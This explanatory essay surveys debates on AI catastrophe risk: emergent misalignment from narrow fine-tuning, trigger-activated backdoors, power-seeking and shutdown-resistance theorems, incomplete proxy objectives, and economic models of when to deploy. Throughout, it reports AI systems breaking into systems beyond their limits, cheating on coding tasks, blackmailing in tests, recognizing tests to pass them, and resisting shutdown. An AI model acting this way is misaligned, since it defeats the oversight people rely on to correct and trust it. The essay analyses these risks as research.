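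Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In another experiment, researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its answers often included numbers with dark associations, such as 666. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained GPT-4o on the numbers alone. GPT-4o also became misaligned, especially when the questions had the same format as the training data. Other teams used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%.

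After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the models behaved like someone with bad intentions, which would be a strange result if training left goals to chance. Countless possible models would write insecure code and otherwise behave normally, and countless others would have some random quirk, such as answering every question about cheese in French. Human writing contains plenty of characters who are malicious in several ways at once, so a model trained on it might fit all 6,000 examples with a single shift towards such a character.

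Follow-up research supports this explanation. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarizes studies that found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to "personas" and help cause the effect. Soligo and colleagues found that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow change of behaviour. Even harmless material, such as outdated classifications of birds, can shift the identity a model adopts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites work by Tagade, Zhou and Feng on reversing the misalignment by strengthening a model's identity.

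*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow training "erodes" a model's safety alignment. Erosion may be part of the cause, but it can't be all of it, because Betley and colleagues also tested a base model, which had learned from text but had no safety training to erode. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

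So traits seem to come in clusters, but it is less clear that goals do. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed". A model that recommends crime in one conversation and praises a dictator in the next isn't carrying out a plan. About 80% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were also free of such content, even on questions chosen to reveal the problem. Minder and colleagues argue that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for how companies train models, and they recommend mixing in ordinary data.

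If goals do form in similar clusters, that is evidence against treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Giving a benign reason for the insecure code prevented the effect, which suggests that developers could steer a model towards a good cluster by controlling what its training data implies about its character. But they could also steer it towards a bad one by mistake. The researchers set out to train a model to write flawed code, and it also talked about enslaving people, a result they describe as surprising.

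Another result bears on Belrose and Pope's point about abrupt changes of behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Networks can therefore learn to switch behaviour sharply on a small cue when the training data rewards it. It is still an open question whether they would learn to do so without such data.

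### Human drives and alien drives

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training largely determines an AI's goals. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it.

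Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of recent misbehaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and an outburst of antisemitism. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. The emergent misalignment results fit this reply well, since the models became recognizable villains rather than pursuing an alien goal such as collecting tiny spirals. The graders in Anthropic's report also fit it, since they seemed to be sparing someone from punishment.

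But being humanlike doesn't make an AI safe. A commenter pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, because people have selfish preferences that others don't share. Barnett and colleagues answer that the bad behaviours are rare in AI systems, as they are in people, and that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should accept AI systems that are morally similar. The second point works against Yudkowsky, who favours enhancing human intelligence, but not against someone who would also be nervous about superintelligent humans.

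They also explain why the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution can change only a creature's genes, which contain none of what its brain learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter that determines the AI's behaviour. They think gradient descent is more like the learning in a brain, which they consider quite predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. Their example is fair, though it concerns a human brain, which already has human instincts and learns from other humans. An AI learns from human writing without those instincts, and people disagree about how much that matters.

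The charge of unfalsifiability has some merit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly and many goals could lead it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives would explain the cookies, including a plan to poison everyone, but the suspicion is silly without specific evidence of such a plan.

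It is silly to suspect a colleague of poisoning the food they bring to work, because millions of people have brought food to work and hardly any of it was poisoned. Those people also hadn't been trained for months to look generous. We have no similar record of AI systems that had a real chance to take power. Still, if we can infer almost nothing about a model's motives from friendly behaviour, we can't infer much from hostile behaviour in tests either, so Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly dismiss the first while relying on the second.

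In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the case for doom to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that a working protein is extremely unlikely to assemble itself by chance, but evolution produces new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins with which people see red and green are about 96% similar, so only a few small changes separate them. Developers likewise start from human data and existing models, and they can study each model before making the next. Gyges thinks it is hard to see how this could suddenly go wrong unless researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing models.

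That is a more serious exception than Gyges suggests. Training on 6,000 coding examples would have looked like a small step, yet it changed the model's character. Gyges is right that developers start their search from the models they already have, but a small change in training data can greatly change a model's behaviour, and can even make it villainous.

### What present behaviour can show

Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that weren't in their training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They also say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing them, finding problems and fixing them. The good behaviour of these models is a reasonable guide to what they are like, because systems that can't plan very far or keep up a deception probably aren't hiding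 much.

Safety tests are a poorer guide to the goals of an AI that could hide them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks such an AI is equally likely to have the goals its developers intended or to have others that it is waiting to act on. If the first kind passes a safety test 99% of the time and the second kind 95% of the time, one pass raises her probability for the intended goals from 50% to only 51%. Twenty passes would raise it to about 70% if each test gave the second kind a fresh chance to slip up. But if the second kind can recognize tests, it may pass them all, and then further passes add almost no evidence. This problem gets worse as AI systems get better at recognizing tests.

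Bad behaviour is easier to interpret in one respect, because it can show that training has failed. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents showed that training hadn't reliably taught them to stay within limits, so current methods don't guarantee this. Barnett and colleagues published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* the year before, so they didn't have to account for the break-in.

The break-in is weaker evidence about what goals much more capable systems will have. The agents were apparently trying to solve a problem people had set them, which looks more like cheating on a task than pursuing a secret long-term goal. Barnett and colleagues had named this kind of cheating, along with flattery, among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already do it. But an AI can do great harm by pursuing even an ordinary goal without respecting limits.

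It is also unclear what a model learns when developers correct such behaviour. If they train the next model not to break into systems, a model that is no longer willing to do it could get the same scores as one that has learned when it would get caught. In the video game, developers could tell the difference by moving the coin. For a more capable AI, they would need to examine its internal workings or understand training well enough to predict what the AI will learn. Betley and colleagues call for a science that can make such predictions. One test would be whether researchers can predict what a model trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code will learn besides how to write such code.

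## Whether optimization turns small errors in goals into catastrophe

Pessimists doubt that developers would avoid disaster even if they could predict what training does and bring an AI's goals close to the ones they intended. A weak AI with a slightly wrong goal does slightly wrong things, but pessimists expect a powerful AI to search so hard for ways to achieve its goal that even a small error ends in disaster. In several mathematical models relevant to this claim, whether a small error is fatal depends mostly on the kind of error.

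### Variables that the objective ignores

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may get a terrible result, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

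Optimization tends to push a variable to an extreme when the variable uses something scarce that could serve the objective instead. Suppose a program divides a factory's budget between production and safety, and its objective counts only production. It spends nothing on safety, because every pound spent there lowers its score. The program might also choose the colour of the walls, but if all paints cost the same, the colour doesn't affect its score. Pessimists expect a powerful AI to compete with people for nearly everything, because matter and energy are useful for almost any large project.

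Two forum posts question how general Russell's point is. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* suggests that the point is less obvious when a system only has to reach plausible values rather than the highest possible ones. A program that has to make 100 widgets has less reason to cut the safety budget than one that has to make as many as it can. As the post's title hints, though, the first program might still take extreme steps to be certain of making exactly 100. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extremes are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. An AI that is unsure what something does might leave it alone in case it turns out to be useful, but this caution protects only things that might matter to the AI's own goal.

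### When leaving something out makes people worse off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In their model, a state of the world *s* has *L* attributes that people value, and people's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how much of everything they can have at once, because C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value bᵢ. People give a robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

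They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute *k* that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value (sₖ = bₖ). If an omitted attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. With invented starting values, and no attribute able to fall below zero, the result looks like this:

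| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the robot in their example helps at first but eventually makes things worse than they were at the start, whichever two attributes the designers choose.

The loss here is modest because the attributes can't go below zero. The main theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* concerns losses without limit. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good,

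{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u},

is compact, which means roughly that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. This condition holds if and only if, for every *u*, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, optimization eventually pushes utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

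Suppose two attributes share a fixed total and the proxy includes only the first, so the robot moves units from the second to the first. Each unit taken from the second hurts people twice as much as the one before (1, 2, 4 and so on), and each unit added to the first helps half as much as the one before (1/2, 1/4 and so on). After ten units, people have gained slightly less than 1 and lost 1,023. If the second attribute reaches its floor after three units, they have lost only 7. If a unit of one attribute always made up for a unit of the other, the condition would fail and the robot could move units forever without hurting anyone.

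Most people would regard extinction as a very low floor, so the model supports the pessimists if an AI's goal gives no weight to human survival or to anything that requires it. But the model doesn't show how likely such a goal is. It also assumes that the attributes affect each other only by competing for resources. In practice, an objective can protect some of the things it omits. For example, a site that made all its users miserable would lose them and its ad revenue.

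Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every attribute omitted from its proxy exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the list of things to leave alone is long and partly unknown. The second remedy is for people to check on the robot regularly and then change its objective or switch it off. That doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice with such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

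Regular checks do work if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when this raises the proxy. People should then give it the attributes with the highest sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is roughly how much utility people get from attribute *i* for each extra unit of resources. At the start of the content example it is 1/2 for ad revenue and engagement quality and only 1/14 for the other two, so the designers' proxy is right at first, but they have to replace it by the time all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps of this kind always improve on the current state, as long as the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, but the robot must also let people change its objective.

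### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a mathematical reason to expect that an AI wouldn't let people switch it off. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a number. The agent knows how its actions affect the world and always follows the best possible policy. They define the power of a state *s* as:

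POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Power in this formula is the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. V is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

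Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room where it can stay forever in either of two positions. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

Turner and colleagues determine what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and considering every possible arrangement of its rewards among the states. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six arrangements. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and one of the room's two positions gets it in the other four. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore enters the room in four of the six. If the room had 1,000 positions and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 arrangements.

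Their general result is that if an agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for each of those states, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour ending up somewhere else as favour ending up there. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

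In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result beyond perfect agents to any system whose choices depend on the expected utility of the outcomes, and to many other systems that would pursue different outcomes if someone changed their settings.

However, rearranging rewards isn't a small error. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe someone who likes robbing old ladies, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more arrangements of the values that favor crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

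Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, acknowledging that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that AI designers usually try to choose a good reward function. The theorem therefore can't show that an AI with nearly the right goal would resist being switched off. It is more relevant to an AI whose goal has little to do with what its designers wanted, and even then it depends on counting every arrangement equally.

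### How strong the pull is for a random goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a very wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to protect itself, keep its goals, improve its abilities and gather resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. If it is right, an AI could be dangerous even if its goal had nothing to do with harming people.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. He represents Sia's desires by giving each possible world a number, which is higher the more she likes that world. He draws these numbers at random and asks whether Sia is more likely to choose some acts than others. He counts an act as favoured if the probability that she chooses it is above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of acts available to her.

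Gallow found that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her desires the same, or give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or gathering resources. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

A bias of this kind can be small. Suppose Sia has three possible acts. One is certain to lead to one world, and each of the others leads to one of two worlds with equal probability. If the values she assigns to the five worlds are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she has about a 37% chance of preferring the certain act, compared with 33% if there were no bias. The certain act has a slight advantage because the average of two worlds' values tends to be middling, while a single world's value is more often very high or very low.

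Gallow's findings and the theorem about shutdown partly address different questions, so they conflict less than they may seem to. In the room example, a random agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to the first position as the reverse, and the same is true of the second position. It still enters the room two-thirds of the time because it can then take whichever position it likes better. Gallow accepts this kind of bias towards having more choices later. But plans that leave choices for later also tend to leave more to chance, which biases a random agent against them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a commenter's example.

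Something can also be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

A pessimist can object that Gallow's random desires are too disorderly. If how much Sia likes one world is unrelated to how much she likes a nearly identical one, extra resources have no general tendency to help her. But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would rank worlds by how many they contained, and more steel and electricity would nearly always help it make more. Gallow invites critics of the probabilities assigned to Sia's possible desires to propose their own, which brings back the problem of choosing an ignorance prior.

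Philosophers also disagree about Sia's bias towards keeping her desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. But an AI that now wants paperclips could foresee that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it might well resist the change even if rationality doesn't require it to.

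### From seeking power to taking control

Even if an AI sought some power, it might not seek enough to harm humanity permanently. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

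He argues that the theorem about shutdown doesn't establish the third claim. At most it shows that an AI would resist being switched off whatever its goal was, so even one with the goal of saving the whales might resist. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that AI systems would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents. Resisting shutdown could still turn a small error into a large one, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy relies on people being able to correct the robot.

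Thorstad also shows that the count of states is easy to change. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80% of arrangements, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would go to Dreamland. If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. One could object that any sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then counting states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

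Defenders of the theorem could reply that most goals would distinguish between futures in the outside world but not between ways of counting sheep. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about AI goals, and the theorem was meant to work without one.

Thorstad thinks AI goals are unlikely to be wrong enough for a catastrophe. In earlier work, researchers gave a simple agent a crude objective, rewarding it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that gave everyone tumours to test cancer treatments faster. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

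This shows that GPT-4o can recognize why the plan is wrong, and a crude objective would not capture those reasons. It is weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do. After Betley and colleagues trained the same model on insecure code, it sometimes recommended harming people, although it could presumably still state the arguments against doing so.

### How close is close enough

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace objects that an AI's goals don't have to match human values exactly. People disagree with one another, and probably would even after careful thought, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fall inside that region, letting it shape the future might be no worse than letting some other person do so. Some values outside the region may also be safe, because incentives can stop those who hold them from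 causing harm, as they do with many bad people. Grace expects this to work less well with more capable AI.

Grace calls the distance between the AI's values and human values *d*, and asks whether training can make it small enough. She expects more data to reduce it. Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value each remove something entirely. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, which a child might do but image generators trained on real faces almost never do. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share human values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

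The content example supports her, because getting the weights somewhat wrong lowers the final total much less than leaving attributes out. If the robot's objective includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue and engagement quality twice the weight they should have, the total is 19.0 out of a possible 20. It is 15.5 with ten times the right weight, and 14.1 with the other two attributes left out.

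There is also a general reason why a small error can be harmless. Let U be what people value and V what the AI values, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε in any state the AI could bring about. If the AI chooses state *a* and people would have chosen state *b*, then:

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because U and V differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because the AI ranks *a* at least as high as *b*. People therefore lose at most 2ε however hard the AI optimizes, so strong optimization doesn't make every small error catastrophic.

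The best reply to Grace is that training can show only that U and V are close in the situations it covers. Suppose an AI can choose among a million plans. It values all but one of them correctly, and none of those is worth more than 10. The remaining plan would kill everyone and is worth −1,000, but the AI values it at 11. The AI's average error is about 0.001, yet if it compares all the plans, it will choose the fatal one. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes a version of this reply.

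This also weakens the comparison with faces. An image generator produces typical faces and doesn't search all possible images for the one a program scores as most face-like. Such a search might well find an image nobody would recognize as a face. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue more broadly that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that they disappear with slight changes to the argument for catastrophe.

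Grace can answer that a useful AI might not search so thoroughly. She distinguishes an agent that takes every opportunity to advance its goal from one that only tends to advance it, such as a household robot that runs on a large set of habits. If relentless optimizers often caused damage, customers would have a reason to buy less relentless systems. An AI's goal might also be short-term, like that of someone who only wants to win her current timed chess game and so has no reason to save for a better coach.

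A limited search reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the AI looked at only 100 of the million plans, chosen at random, it would have a 0.01% chance of finding the fatal one. Over 10,000 decisions like this, the chance would rise to about 63%. If the AI's mistakes were less deadly, people could correct its goal after the first one, unless that mistake had also left them unable to do so.

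## What uncertainty in both directions means for decisions

Suppose novelty adds as much probability to a wonderful outcome as to human extinction, and nothing about training or optimization favours either one. The added chance of a wonderful outcome still may not make up for the added chance of extinction. Few people would press a button with an even chance of doubling everyone's income or killing everyone, because dying is much worse for a person than a doubled income is good. Extinction is also permanent, whereas people who pass up a gain can often try for it later.

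Even if catastrophe and an extremely good outcome are equally likely, whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the good outcome includes and what people would face without it. For example, more people would be tempted to take the risk if the good outcome included an end to ageing, especially people who are dying.

### What advanced AI could offer

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom describes the central idea of *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as a century of scientific progress in a decade. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines treatments that regrow the neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease, or kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Economists have also considered growth of 10% a year, which would double incomes about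 every seven years, compared with about every 35 years at the 2% Americans are used to.

Even people who expect doom may want these benefits. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Enthusiasts can also take the dangers seriously. In a follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes risks such as misaligned AI, misuse and concentration of power. But, as Haggstrom complains, Amodei sees no alternative to building more capable AI.

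AI might also protect humanity from other catastrophes, so even someone who cares only about human survival shouldn't always wait for a perfectly safe system. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful AI would remove them. If the AI's own risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year removes 0.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.1. After about fifteen years, the AI's risk is down to about 1%, and waiting another year adds about as much risk as it removes. Binder (2021) weighed the two kinds of risk in a similar way in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

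### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. If *g* is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction, then running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption per person by e^(*gT*) and leaves a survival chance of e^(−δ*T*). Society should keep running it as long as:

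δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today it is about 6, since they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, running the AI for another year is worth it, because the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption and the growth adds 10%. But v(c) rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should stop running the AI when v(c) reaches 10.

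How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times as rich and would have taken a 33% risk of extinction. Economists often assume stronger risk aversion. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, rather than the 1 implied by logarithmic utility, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

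If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so society shouldn't run the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risk figures and says our uncertainty surely includes both. The model would therefore give no single answer to someone whose range of probabilities covers both.

Under the same utility functions, two equally likely extremes are far from cancelling. With a coefficient of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so extinction would lower it by 6 and infinite wealth would raise it by only 1. Under logarithmic utility, people would have to become about 400 times richer for the gain to equal the loss from extinction.

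Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would want to run the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would refuse even at a 1% yearly risk.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

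| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

"Longer lives" means life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. This has a large effect because, in the model, extra years of life don't lose value as people get more of them, but extra money does. With a coefficient of 2, doubling lifespans makes people willing to accept about six times as much risk for 10% growth, while replacing that growth with infinite wealth raises the risk they will accept by only about two percentage points.

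Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also brings longer lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because so many future people would benefit. This result assumes that, without AI, people would never live longer than they do now. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within a century anyway, refusing AI would delay longer lives by only a century, a small part of a very long future.

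Jones also treats the certain death of 10% of people as exactly as bad as a 10% chance of extinction, but acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse. The model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. A coding error affected the original results on pauses, and some pauses are worthwhile under the corrected code.

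### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the risk that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

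(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's simplest model of when to launch, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, while safety research keeps reducing the risk from AI. If that risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. This relative gain of 2.5% only just offsets the deaths during that year, so the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 19%.

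The 2.5% death rate is too high for judging short delays. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today are not close to death, and fewer than 0.8% die in a year. At that rate, under the same model, people would wait until the risk was about 6%, or somewhat higher because people age as they wait.

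Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. One version of the model therefore values each extra year less than the one before, but the adjustment is mild. Before any discounting of the future, a life 35 times as long still counts as about 14 times as good. Someone who thought it only twice as good would refuse any risk of death above 50%.

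In a more detailed version of the model, safety research goes fastest once a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan in many scenarios is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using the system widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, they should let the results determine the length of the pause, launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Real tests may be less informative, because a dangerous system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over, which the model doesn't allow for.

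### Who counts and who decides

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive now. Haggstrom objects that many of these people care about future generations, and that their wishes matter as well as the length and quality of their lives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said of counting only existing people, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance", but he thought it could be part of a more complete view.

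Another participant replied that this choice determines the answer in advance. If only the living count, and only AI can let them live for centuries, they should obviously accept an enormous risk. The same critic asked what politicians would say if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, even though it wouldn't shorten anyone's life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. They do, but someone can care less about future people and still care a great deal whether there are any.

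Bostrom's earlier work used the opposite standard. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes his estimate that a future in space could support more than 10^23 human lives, and disputes his conclusion that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion is worth 100 billion lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. Even a tiny improvement in safety would then justify a long delay. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to launch AI now or wait for centuries.

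Existing people also have different interests. An 85-year-old may have no other chance of living to 120, while a healthy teenager can wait decades for a safer system. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Surgery is a poor analogy here because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only her own life.

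### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when a step is irreversible and people are still learning about its effects. For example, suppose AI has a 60% chance of a good outcome worth +100 and a 40% chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Building it now is worth +20 on average, which is better than never building it. But suppose ten years of research would show which outcome to expect, and the delay would reduce the value of the good outcome to +80. People would then build the AI only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth +48 on average.

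Waiting would be much less valuable if people could undo a bad outcome by switching the AI off, because they could build it now and see what happened. It would also be less valuable if they were sure AI was worth exactly +20, because no discovery could change their decision. Wider uncertainty in both directions can therefore be a reason to wait, even when it doesn't make catastrophe more likely than a wonderful outcome.

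Waiting is useful only if people learn something or make AI safer in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing in those ten years, the delay would lower the value of building AI from +20 to +8. Bostrom's argument for pausing late depends on researchers learning most from a system that already exists. By then, though, it may be harder to stop companies from using it. Delay also causes irreversible harm, since someone who dies in 2030 can't benefit from a cure found in 2035.

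A real pause could also go wrong. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways this could happen:

- If governments pause AI too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again later.
- Development may move to secret military programmes or less cooperative countries.
- Chips may keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden leap when the pause ends.
- A temporary ban may become permanent, or its enforcement may make governments more authoritarian.

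### Whether to take the plunge

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land safely. He replies that "ongoing stasis" is not an option, because radical technological change is coming anyway and the American dominance that has kept Americans relatively safe is under strain. Since people will face great uncertainty whatever they do, he thinks they should at least get the benefits of AI, including its help with other existential risks. He also worries that China will build the technology if America waits, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation.

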